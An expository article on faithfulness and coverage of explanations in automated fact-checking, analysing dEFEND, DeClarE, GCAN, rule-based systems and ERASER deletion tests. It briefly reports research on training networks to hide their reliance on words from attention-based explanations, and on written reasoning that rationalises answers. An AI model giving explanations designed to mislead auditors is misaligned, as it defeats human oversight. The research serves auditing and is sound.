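# The Completeness and Faithfulness of Explanations in Automated Fact-Checking

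## What a fact-checking explanation is and how it can be judged

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. The task comes from journalism, where organisations such as the American site PolitiFact choose statements by public figures, gather evidence, and publish a verdict with their reasons. One check can take a professional several hours or days (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*), and new claims appear faster than people can check them.

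A fact-checking system gives each claim a verdict, such as true, half-true, false or not enough information. Some systems also explain the verdict. Guo and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. First, the label "false" alone often fails to persuade readers and may even strengthen their belief in the claim. Second, many of the models are neural networks whose workings people can't directly interpret. An explanation therefore has to accurately reflect both the evidence about the claim and the computation that produced the verdict. Because it can do one without the other, researchers need separate names and tests for the two.

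### From a claim to a verdict

A PolitiFact article from 2010 serves as an example. On 7 June 2010, seven weeks into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, defended offshore drilling on his blog. He called the Gulf disaster an exception and wrote that "the last major oil spill from a drilling accident in America" had happened in 1969. Mariano (2010), in *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*, checked this against a report by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group. The 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, was the largest at an American offshore well, releasing an estimated 100,000 barrels, and ranks seventh among such blowouts worldwide. But two American blowouts in 1970 rank eighth and tenth, and six more after 1990 released nearly 13,700 barrels in total. Three scientists also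 told Mariano that the volume of a spill is a poor guide to its harm, and that much smaller spills have been devastating. Mariano rated the claim False.

The claim later entered a research dataset, and *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) prints it with the ruling Half-True. But PolitiFact's own round-up of that week's checks, *Fact-checking the oil spill* (Holan, 2010), also gives the ruling as False. The error is easy to miss because the dataset's builders strip out sentences that name the verdict. In the remaining text, PolitiFact concedes that the largest blowout was in 1969 but denies that it was the last major one, which would fit Half-True almost as well as False.

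Software that attempts the same job works in stages. It first picks out claims worth checking, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases but not "water is wet". Next it searches a trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, for documents relevant to the claim and selects the few most important sentences or passages. A verdict model then takes the claim and the selected passages and outputs a label. Explanation usually comes last, and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still lists it as an emerging addition to the other steps.

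A mistake in an early step can carry through to the verdict. Johnson's campaign cited, among other evidence, a 2008 newspaper article in which the federal Minerals Management Service called Santa Barbara the last "significant" drilling spill. A system that retrieved only this article would have good reason to label the claim supported. An explanation that quoted the article would describe the verdict step accurately but would not show that the search had failed. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) surveyed ten systems that give explanations and found that all of them explained only the verdict step.

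For the same reason, a verdict from such a system is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues observe that most systems do not check whether their source of evidence is reliable, so "true" means only "coherent with the evidence retrieved". They prefer to label claims as supported or refuted, which avoids saying directly whether the claims are true.

### Textual entailment

Most verdict models rely on textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis is true whenever a premise is. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example that "it rains heavily today" entails "it rains today". The reverse does not hold, since the rain may be light.

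Fact-checking can be set up with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, as *XFEVER* (2023), a study of fact verification across languages, describes. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence entails the claim, "refuted" if it contradicts the claim, and "not enough information" if it does neither. The model assigns a probability to each label and returns the most probable one. Researchers call that label's probability the model's confidence, and many tests of explanations measure how it changes. A "half-true" verdict fits this scheme less well because it usually means that the evidence supports one part of a claim and contradicts another.

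The oil-spill claim shows that the comparison can depend on assumptions missing from the evidence. The sentence about 1970 contradicts Johnson only if a blowout among the world's ten largest counts as major. The scientists' remarks contradict him only if a spill is major because of its harm, not its volume. A model must have learned these assumptions in training, or else reach its verdict some other way.

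Some models reach a verdict without relying on the evidence. Lyu and colleagues report that a model can do fairly well on entailment datasets with only the hypothesis as input, because the people who wrote the examples unintentionally introduced statistical cues. Kotonya and Toni describe a similar weakness in FEVER, a hand-built dataset of about 185,000 claims derived from Wikipedia, which has quirks that a model can exploit to score well. A model that relies on such cues might refute Johnson's claim simply because training claims that contained "the last" were often false. Its verdict would be correct, but it would not have used the petroleum report to reach it.

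### The forms an explanation takes

The simplest explanations are highlights, which mark words or passages of the input as important to the verdict. Many early systems chose the words by their attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next internal representation. Other methods delete a word and measure how the output changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes highlights of single words from highlights that link two words or two phrases. This distinction matters in fact-checking because the task is to compare a claim with evidence. In the oil-spill check, a reader learns very little from a highlighted "1970", but can see where the conflict lies from a link between "last major oil spill" in the claim and "two other U.S. spills, both in 1970" in the evidence.

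A rationale is a set of words or sentences that a system extracts from the input and offers as the reason for its verdict. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that produce rationales. It is based on the idea that a rationale should be enough to make the prediction. A few fact-checking systems instead give a logical derivation, which is a chain of rules applied to facts in a database. People who read logic can follow these derivations easily, but the systems can check only claims that their databases and rules cover.

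Summaries come closer to what journalists publish. An extractive summary copies whole sentences from the evidence, and an abstractive one rewrites them. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*, consider abstractive summaries more likely to contain hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. Free-text explanations do more than summarize and may include information that is not in the input. Written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, is free text that a language model produces step by step before its answer.

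Eldifrawi and colleagues illustrate the difference between a summary and stepwise reasoning with the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960. A summary might state that Christopher Nolan, born in 1970, directed the film, and leave the reader to notice that the dates conflict. Stepwise reasoning identifies the film, then its director, then the director's year of birth, and concludes that the claim is false. Guo and colleagues make a related criticism of systems that only list the evidence they retrieved. They want a justification to show how the evidence leads to the verdict, including any assumptions or common knowledge used.

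Systems also differ in when they generate the explanation. Some produce the verdict and explanation separately, so the two may contradict each other. Others feed the verdict into the explanation generator, which removes most contradictions, but the generator then produces a justification for a wrong verdict as readily as for a right one. A single model can also learn both tasks together, or write its reasons first and derive the verdict from them. Even when the reasons come first, they may not show what led to the verdict. Sun cites several studies in which the written steps rationalised an answer and did not reflect what had influenced it.

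### Faithfulness to the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a generator that learns from human-written explanations and adds a paragraph to each verdict. It is trained to write like a person, but nothing in its training ties the paragraph to the model that produced the verdict.

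Consider such a system applied to Johnson's claim:

> The claim is false. The Santa Barbara blowout of 1969 was the largest at an American offshore well. But two blowouts in 1970 were also among the ten largest in the world, six more have followed since 1990, and scientists say far smaller spills have done great damage.

This explanation contains every main point of Mariano's article and no mistakes. But if the verdict model outputs False with the same confidence when someone blanks out the evidence, because it relies on the claim's wording, the explanation is complete but unfaithful to the model. A reader would wrongly infer that the system would have ruled differently had there been no blowouts in 1970. The reader would also have no warning that the system is likely to misjudge the next true claim that begins with "the last".

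Readers cannot see the failure in the text itself. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-written reference answers, because an explanation should account for a model's errors as well as its successes. A gain in users' performance does not prove faithfulness either. In an example they invent, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model works.

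The remaining option is to test the model by changing its input or comparing it with other models. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on assumptions that are nearly impossible to satisfy fully. One is that each part of the input contributes independently. The oil-spill evidence may not meet this assumption, because the 1970 blowouts and the scientists' remarks could each be enough to refute the claim, so removing one may change nothing while the other remains. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They reason that any explanation simplifies the model, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input on which the two differ. They think it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on a measure since then. Sun found that training a model to score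 better on one test of faithfulness for written reasoning did not reliably improve its scores on others, and interprets this as a sign that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness.

### Faithfulness to the evidence, coverage and plausibility

Fact-checking needs another kind of faithfulness, to the evidence rather than to the model. An explanation is faithful to the evidence to the extent that the evidence supports all its statements. Anyone with the explanation and the sources can check this without access to the model. The result depends on which sources count as evidence. A column that Johnson's campaign sent to PolitiFact puts the Santa Barbara spill at 80,000 barrels, so an explanation with that figure would be faithful to the column but would conflict with the petroleum report. Eldifrawi and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, for agreement between the explanation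 and the verdict. A well-argued defence of a wrong verdict would meet that standard.

An explanation can also stay within the evidence and leave out what matters:

> False. There were fourteen blowouts at American offshore wells between 1969 and 2007.

The petroleum report supports the figure. But Johnson wrote about major spills, and his claim is compatible with any number of minor ones. Mariano noticed this gap and went on to ask whether any of the later blowouts had been major. The explanation lacks coverage, which Atanasova and colleagues define as containing the important information and missing no important point that contributes to the fact-check. Omissions can mislead readers as well as weaken an argument. The statement that the country's largest well blowout took place in 1969 is just as faithful to the evidence, but on its own it would lead most readers to think Johnson was right.

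Plausibility protects against neither fault, as a third answer to the same claim shows:

> False. Johnson has forgotten the Exxon Valdez, which spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, twenty years after Santa Barbara.

The explanation gives the wrong reason for a correct verdict, because the Exxon Valdez was a tanker and the claim concerns drilling accidents, although many readers will recognise the name and the date fits. Mariano's article mentions the ship only to note that the figures exclude it. The article also describes a grounded ship in Massachusetts and a broken storage tank in Panama to show how much harm a modest spill can do. A system that used either example out of context would make the same mistake.

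The Exxon Valdez answer might still be faithful to the model. If the model refuted the claim because of the tanker, the explanation accurately reports a bad reason, which a developer would want to see. Guo and colleagues allow for this when they ask that a justification reflect the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct. A newspaper reader wants something else from an explanation and may be misled by this one.

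### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

The word "comprehensive" is especially confusing because the literature uses it for both coverage and the result of a deletion test. DeYoung and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. They collected "comprehensive rationales", in which annotators marked all the evidence for an answer. They also defined a "comprehensiveness" score, which is the fall in the model's confidence when the rationale is deleted from the input. A large fall indicates that the model depended on the deleted words. Kotonya and Toni call rule-based explanations "more comprehensive" than attention highlights, without referring to a deletion test.

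Coverage and the comprehensiveness score can disagree because coverage compares the explanation with what a competent fact-checker would include, while the score measures how much the model depends on the rationale. If a model refutes Johnson's claim almost entirely because of the sentence about 1970, and its rationale consists of that sentence, deleting it sharply lowers the model's confidence and the score is high. Coverage is still poor, because the rationale omits the scientists' testimony, which Mariano considered the more important objection. If a model instead relies on the wording of the claim, but its rationale marks every relevant sentence in the article, coverage is as good as it can be. The score is then close to zero, because deleting all that evidence hardly affects the verdict.

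"Completeness" is also used inconsistently. Eldifrawi and colleagues define it as validity in full context, but later use it for what Atanasova and colleagues measured as coverage.

### Ten systems and eight properties

People have also wanted these explanations to have qualities other than faithfulness and coverage. Kotonya and Toni compared ten systems, including one of their own, on eight desirable properties. They took seven from a general list of requirements for machine-learning explanations and added impartiality from the literature on journalism.

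| Property | What it requires of an explanation | Systems credited, of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | A correction of the claim, or a pointer to the faulty part | 0 |
| Causality | A causal account of how the input led to the verdict | 0 |
| Chronology | Attention to when the claim was made | 0 |
| Interactivity | A way for users to give feedback | 2 |
| Impartiality | Freedom from bias in the evidence | 2 |
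| Coherence | Consistency with what the reader already knows | 3 |
| Parsimony | All the information needed, with little redundancy | 7 |
| Context | Enough surrounding material to understand it | 10 |

The three empty rows would all have mattered for Johnson's claim. An actionable explanation would correct the claim by stating that the largest American offshore well blowout before the Gulf disaster happened in 1969. A causal explanation would identify what in the evidence would have to differ for the verdict to change. Chronology matters because Johnson wrote while oil was still flowing into the Gulf and explicitly excluded that spill. A system that ignored the post's date and context could cite Deepwater Horizon to refute a claim he had not made.

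The counts record whether a system's design considered a property at all. Kotonya and Toni state that they did not assess how well any system met it. Some of the credits are generous. All ten systems get credit for context because their explanations appear alongside the claim or other input. The two credited with impartiality are rule-based systems that output database facts instead of prose. Kotonya and Toni call this a step towards impartiality but acknowledge that no system considered the property explicitly. They deny attention-based and text-generating methods credit for coherence because the output of these methods can vary from run to run, yet they credit their own text-generating system, for which they had defined measures of coherence.

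Model faithfulness is not among the eight properties. The survey covers completeness only in its definition of parsimony, which requires all the information needed, yet it counts systems that output word clouds or isolated words as parsimonious. Published results could not have filled these gaps, since the survey found no evaluation of the explanations for two of the ten systems.

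## dEFEND and other systems that explain by attention weights

Six of the ten systems that Kotonya and Toni surveyed take their explanations from attention weights. These explanations seem to come from inside the model, and they require almost no extra computation because the network already computes the weights to reach its verdict. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a large weight on a word means that the word led to the verdict. dEFEND, DeClarE and GCAN show what these explanations look like and how far their developers tested them.

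### From scores to weights

A neural network represents each word of a text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An encoder then recomputes the vectors so that each also carries information from the surrounding words. To reach a verdict, the network has to combine the results, h₁ to hₙ, into a single vector c. It could take a plain average, but a network with attention takes a weighted one:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

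The attention weights α₁ to αₙ are positive and add up to 1. To compute them, the network gives each word a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides the result by the total for all the words, an operation called softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three words become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the scoring function, along with the rest of the network, to improve the verdicts.

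The weight of 0.67 applies to h₁, which after encoding no longer describes the first word alone, so it should not be read as that word's share of the responsibility for the verdict. Weights are also never negative, so they do not show whether a word counted for or against the verdict.

### How dEFEND links sentences and comments

*dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) presents a system meant to detect fake news articles on social media and explain each detection. The system uses the article and readers' comments on it, without retrieving outside evidence, on the assumption that some readers will notice what is wrong. For example, one commenter on a false story about remarks by Mike Pence wrote that he had watched Pence on CBS that morning and heard no such remarks.

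The network encodes the article in two stages. It first combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, using attention over the words. It then processes the sentence vectors in both directions, so that each vector also includes information from neighbouring sentences. Comments are short, so the network encodes each one into a vector in a single stage, using attention over its words.

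The next step, co-attention, relates the two sets of vectors. If S holds the vectors of the N sentences and C those of the T comments, the network computes an affinity matrix

F = tanh(CᵀWS)

where W is a matrix of learned parameters. F has a row for each comment and a column for each sentence, and each entry measures how strongly that comment relates to that sentence. The network uses F to let the comments influence the sentence scores and the sentences influence the comment scores. Softmax then yields one weight per sentence and one per comment. The weighted average of the sentences and the weighted average of the comments go together into a final layer, which outputs the probability that the article is fake. Training uses only the labels "true" and "fake", so the network never receives an example of a good explanation.

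The explanation consists of two ranked lists, one of the sentences with the largest weights and one of the comments with the largest weights. F contains a score for every pair of sentence and comment, but the lists leave these scores out, so a reader has to work out which sentence a comment answers.

One article in the paper claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians during the nuclear negotiations. The comment with the largest weight, 0.0160, objects that a president has no power to grant citizenship and that this would take an act of Congress. It is a good explanation because it identifies the sentence at fault and gives a reason. A comment asking whether graft isn't an offence even for an ex-president has a weight of 0.0086. The meaningless fragment "Walkaway from their" has a weight of 0.0080, higher than the 0.0051 for an intelligible comment.

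Shu and colleagues present these figures as a success, because the fragment ranks below the two more useful comments. But such a list represents little of the model's input. The weights of all the comments on a story add up to 1, so the top comment has less than 2 per cent of the weight, and a list of five can account for at most 8 per cent. The PolitiFact stories in the dataset average about 217 comments each. With that many comments, equal weights would be roughly 0.005, so the top comment would count only about three times as much as a typical one. A reader who sees five comments may reasonably assume that they determined the verdict, when it may rest on the combined effect of hundreds.

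Using comments as evidence is also risky. Kotonya and Toni point out that dEFEND does not verify comments and assumes that commenters are trustworthy. People who spread false stories can exploit this. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose later system *EMIF* has a similar design, list deleted objections, fake supportive comments and hijacked accounts among the ways to corrupt a comment section.

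### The highlights of DeClarE and GCAN

DeClarE appeared a year before dEFEND and draws its evidence from the web. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) submitted each PolitiFact claim to a search engine, took the top 30 results, and extracted the 100-word snippet from each page that was most relevant to the claim. The network uses each snippet, along with who made the claim and who published the page, to estimate the claim's credibility, and then averages the estimates. The explanation is the snippet with words shaded according to their attention weights.

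DeClarE computes a word's weight from that word's own vector and the average vector of the words in the claim, so the surrounding words do not affect the weight. In a snippet about Eric Johnson's oil-spill claim, "major" would receive the same weight in Johnson's own sentence as in the sentence that refutes him. Context affects only the encoded vectors that the weights multiply, and the shading does not show those vectors.

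Senator Barbara Boxer claimed that the plan of her opponent, Carly Fiorina, would mean slashing Social Security and Medicare. DeClarE rated the claim false and highlighted "barely true" and "sketchy evidence" in a *New York Times* passage. Popat and colleagues offer this example as evidence that the network gives weight to the words that matter. But the passage quotes a "Mr Adair" on the claim, evidently Bill Adair, then PolitiFact's editor, and "Barely True" was one of PolitiFact's ratings at the time. The researchers had discarded pages from PolitiFact's website to avoid biasing the model, but the newspaper passage still contained PolitiFact's ruling. If the highlights are faithful to the model, it reproduced a published verdict without using any evidence about Fiorina's plan. A developer would want to know that, although a casual reader would probably find the highlighted words convincing.

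*GCAN* (Lu and Li, 2020) addressed a harder case, short tweets that people retweet without comment. Its network takes the words of the tweet and the profiles of 40 users who retweeted it, including each user's number of followers, the age of the account and whether Twitter had verified it. One co-attention module relates the words to the sequence of retweeters, and another relates the words to a graph that connects the retweeters by the similarity of their profiles. The explanation consists of a word cloud, with words sized by their attention weights, and a display of the retweeters with the largest weights.

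The most prominent words are "breaking" and "strict" in a false tweet about a patient in Kansas at risk of Ebola, and "confirmed" and "irrelevant" in a true tweet about the police shooting in Ferguson. Lu and Li note that this fits earlier findings that fake news tends to use dramatic language. The highlights may well be faithful to a model that classifies tweets by style, but they give a reader no reason to doubt that the patient existed.

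GCAN's explanations also leave out part of the model by design. Its final layer combines five vectors. One describes the sequence of retweeters and bypasses co-attention. Two come from the graph module, whose weights Lu and Li exclude from the explanation because people cannot readily interpret them. The word cloud and the list of suspicious users therefore reflect only the remaining two vectors.

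### What the developers evaluated

Only dEFEND's developers measured the quality of their explanations. They compared dEFEND's ranking of an article's sentences with that of ClaimBuster, a separate model that scores how worthwhile a sentence is to check. dEFEND matched ClaimBuster better than an earlier attention network did, and much better than chance. On PolitiFact stories, its average precision exceeded 0.8 when a sentence next to ClaimBuster's choice also counted as a match. But ClaimBuster was trained on election debates to recognise factual statements, and its score does not depend on whether a statement is false. Agreement with ClaimBuster therefore shows that dEFEND selects checkable sentences, but not that it selects the ones that made the article fake.

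To evaluate the comments, Shu and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each of 50 fake stories, three workers compared the top five comments from dEFEND with the top five from HPA-BLSTM, another attention-based detector, and chose the better list. dEFEND's lists won 98 of the 150 votes and a majority on 32 of the 50 stories.

The workers also rated each comment from 0, "not explainable at all", to 4, "highly explainable". The researchers summarised these ratings with NDCG, a ranking measure that equals 1 when the best comments come first. dEFEND averaged 0.71 and HPA-BLSTM 0.55. The preference for dEFEND is clear but not overwhelming, since most workers preferred HPA-BLSTM's list on 18 stories. Every story was fake, so the test did not assess explanations for true ones.

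These ratings measure plausibility. The workers judged whether a comment explained why a story was fake. Their task did not depend on how dEFEND had reached its verdict, so the same comments attached to a different detector would have received the same ratings.

There is less evidence for the other two systems. Popat and colleagues print four shaded snippets and report no measurement of their quality. Lu and Li show word clouds for two tweets, attention maps for six, and a case study of suspicious users. These examples illustrate the methods but cannot show how often they work.

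Claims that one of these systems beat another are about the accuracy of their verdicts, not the quality of their explanations. GCAN classified 88 per cent of tweets correctly on one dataset and 91 per cent on another, compared with 74 and 70 per cent for dEFEND. Lu and Li describe the dEFEND they ran as relating text to user profiles, so it lacked the reader comments it was designed to use.

### A test against journalists' choices

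In *CMA-R*, Tian, Zhang and Lau (2024) compared attention with other methods on a task with a known answer. They used PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours grouped into stories, such as the rumour that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola. In 46 stories, journalists had marked the tweet that settled whether the rumour was true. A story has about 20 candidate tweets, each with its replies, so a random choice would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

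The researchers trained classifiers on other PHEME tweets to label rumours as true, false or unverified. They then used each explanation method to pick the most important tweet in each of the 46 stories. For attention, they averaged the weights over each tweet and its replies. Their own method, CMA-R, masks one tweet and its replies at a time and measures how far the probabilities of the three labels shift. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and a method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word. The best classifier, DUCK, gave these results:

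| Method | Classifier | Decisive tweet found | With extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 5% | 5% |
| Attention | DUCK | 26% | 30% |
| LIME | DUCK | 26% | 28% |
| Gradients | DUCK | 46% | 48% |
| Masking (CMA-R) | DUCK | 65% | 70% |
| Attention in dEFEND | its own | 20% | 22% |
| Attention in GCAN | its own | 28% | 28% |

The 70 per cent is about 32 stories and the 30 per cent about 14. The gap is widest for false rumours. Among the 15 that DUCK correctly labelled false after the extra training, attention found the decisive tweet in 2 and masking found it in 9.

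The rows for dEFEND and GCAN are less informative. Tian and colleagues had to adapt both systems. GCAN, for example, was not designed to select a tweet. Both systems were also less accurate classifiers than DUCK, so a low figure may reflect a weaker model as much as a poor method of explanation. The two-point rise for dEFEND amounts to one story out of 46.

Agreement with journalists is only indirect evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. The journalists marked the tweet that settled the question for people, but a classifier might have relied on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this problem in human reference answers.

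For DUCK, masking picked the journalists' tweet in 70 per cent of stories and attention picked it in 30 per cent, so the two methods must have picked different tweets in at least 40 per cent. In those stories, the tweet with the largest attention weight was not the one whose removal changed the output most. Masking, like any deletion test, can miss duplicated evidence, but it measures an effect on the verdict, and attention weights often failed to predict that effect.

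### Is attention an explanation?

The general dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that moving the weights to different words should change the output. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and textual entailment, mainly with networks that process text in both directions, as DeClarE's encoder does.

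To test agreement, they ranked the words of each input by attention, by gradients, and by how much the output changed when they left a word out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With a simpler encoder that does not mix information between words, it rose to about 0.65. This supports the suspicion that mixing causes much of the problem, since a weight on h₁ may reflect information from elsewhere in the text.

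The results were less damaging for textual entailment, the task closest to fact-checking. On every other dataset, deletion agreed considerably better with gradients than with attention, which made attention look like the outlier. Even on the entailment dataset, attention correlated only moderately with either measure, at around 0.4.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the largest weight fell on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same output, so the highlighting could lead a reader to attribute the same prediction to either a sensible word or a meaningless one. In many cases, even shuffling the weights at random made little difference to the output. The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine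 a positive diagnosis and moving weight away from them changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the experiment with altered weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards, separately for each input, do not belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that attention may offer one of several explanations, so finding a second one does not make the first false.

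Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights and retrained the network. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so attention contributed little there and could hardly explain anything. In another test, they transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.75 with the transferred weights and 0.40 with equal ones. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks that made nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on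 whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and advised caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

Developers of fact-checking systems often report what happens when they remove attention, which provides a simple check similar to the equal-weights test. In DeClarE, adding attention to the basic network left the F1 score on PolitiFact claims at 0.66, although another measure of accuracy rose slightly. Its attention may therefore matter little to those verdicts. Lu and Li found that GCAN lost much of its accuracy without co-attention. This shows that the mechanism helps, but not that the words with the largest weights led to a particular verdict.

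*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train a network to put almost no attention on chosen words while still relying on them, usually with little loss of accuracy. A small weight therefore does not prove that a word was unimportant, and an outside auditor cannot rule out bias by inspecting the words a system highlights.

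None of this proves that the highlights of dEFEND or GCAN are unfaithful. Jain and Wallace explicitly excluded the kind of two-way attention that both systems use. But the defence of attention supports it mainly as a source of plausible explanations. Developers who present weights as the reason for a verdict therefore need to test that claim on their own model, and the developers of dEFEND and GCAN did not report such a test.

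Later papers still presented attention weights as explanations. *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (2023) uses co-attention "for interpreting model predictions". Dong and colleagues adopt nearly the same equations as dEFEND and state that the attention weights make their model interpretable. Fact-checking with large language models has since made these networks look dated. *Verify as You Go* (2026), which presents a browser extension built on a large language model, classes DeClarE and its successors as "classical", but credits one of those successors with better interpretability because that system combines attention over words with attention over documents.

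### Explanations from rules

A system can avoid the problem by reaching its verdict through steps that people can inspect. Kotonya and Toni describe two such systems, both from 2019: ExFaKT, by Gad-Elrab and colleagues, and another by Ahmadi and colleagues. Both systems use knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as subject, relation and object, and Horn rules, which state that a conclusion follows if certain conditions all hold.

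An explanation could refute the claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960 by listing who directed the film, the year he was born, and the rule that a person has only one year of birth. A reader could then check every step and see which fact would have to change for the claim to be true. Attention highlights on "director" and "1960" would not show the reader those facts or the rule.

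Kotonya and Toni judge such explanations to be more comprehensive than attention highlights by comparing designs and examples, without measuring comprehensiveness. There is a good argument for their judgement, since a derivation that produces the verdict cannot omit a step on which the verdict depends. But it can omit evidence that the database lacks, so it may fully explain how the system reached its verdict and still cover the question poorly.

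Both systems are hard to scale because they must mine rules from a knowledge base for each claim. Such a database can easily represent a director's year of birth, but it can represent Johnson's claim about the last major oil spill only if someone first defines "major" in terms that the database records. DeClarE and dEFEND accept almost any text, which is a large part of their appeal. Kotonya and Toni mention later work on a shared, extensible collection of rules, which would reduce the labour of mining them but would not by itself define terms such as "major".

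## The ERASER tests on FEVER: deleting the highlighted text

One way to test whether a highlighted word led to a verdict is to delete it, run the model again and see what changes. DeYoung and colleagues based two scores on this idea and applied them to seven datasets in which people had marked the text that justifies each label. Their benchmark, ERASER, gave researchers a common way to compare attention with other highlighting methods. One of the datasets is FEVER, so ERASER directly tests highlights for fact-checking.

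FEVER stands for Fact Extraction and VERification. In the original task, a system has to find the relevant Wikipedia sentences before giving a verdict. DeYoung and colleagues made the task easier by dropping claims labelled "not enough information" and claims with evidence in more than one article. This left 110,190 claims that a single article supports or refutes. "The director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960" would be dropped, because checking it requires articles about both the film and Christopher Nolan. The articles average 12 sentences and 327 tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The human rationales cover about a fifth of the text.

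### The two scores

Let x be the whole input, r the rationale, and j the verdict that model m reaches on x. The model gives this verdict the probability m(x)ⱼ. The comprehensiveness score is the fall in that probability when someone deletes the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

The sufficiency score is the fall when the model sees only the rationale:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

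A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting it greatly lowers the model's confidence in its verdict. It also has a low sufficiency score, because keeping only the rationale lowers that confidence very little. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, since a high score means the rationale is insufficient.

Suppose a model reads Nolan's Wikipedia article and assigns a probability of 0.90 to the verdict that the claim "Christopher Nolan was born in 1960" is refuted. The table gives invented results for three possible rationales. The claim stays in the input in every case.

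| Rationale | "Refuted" without it | Comprehensiveness | "Refuted" from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born in 1970" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "film director" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "1968" | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

"Born in 1970" does well on both scores. The model does just as well without "film director", and those words alone give it little basis for a prediction. The last rationale, "1968", is the date of a film that the article mentions. Deleting it makes the model more confident, so the comprehensiveness score is negative. The date may have counted slightly in favour of the claim because it is in the 1960s. The sufficiency score can also be negative, which means that the model is more confident when the rest of the text is removed. On MultiRC, an ERASER dataset of reading-comprehension questions, one method's sufficiency score averaged −0.079.

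Many highlighting methods give every token an importance score but don't specify how many tokens make up the rationale. Rather than rely on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the falls in the model's confidence. In a FEVER article of average length, these shares are about 3, 16, 33, 65 and 163 tokens. If confidence falls by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.41, the total is 1.08. The published formula also counts a starting point with nothing deleted, so it divides by six and gives 0.18. Averaged sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that it keeps the top tokens and deletes the rest.

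The averaging comes from the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC), a test that Samek and others designed for image classifiers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes it formally. AOPC tests whether a method's ranking of the parts of an input agrees with the model's behaviour when the tester changes those parts in that order. This is narrower than faithfulness to the model's reasoning in general, because the result may depend on how the tester changes the parts.

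### Results on FEVER

DeYoung and colleagues compared highlighting methods on a single FEVER model, so all the highlights explained the same verdicts. The model uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent each token by a vector that reflects its context. A second network then processes the vectors in both directions and combines them by attention. The model's F1 score was 0.87.

Besides attention, the researchers tested gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small changes in each token, and LIME, which deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. As a baseline, they gave the tokens random scores and averaged ten runs.

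| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |

The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 if a method ranks every token in the human rationale above all tokens outside it.

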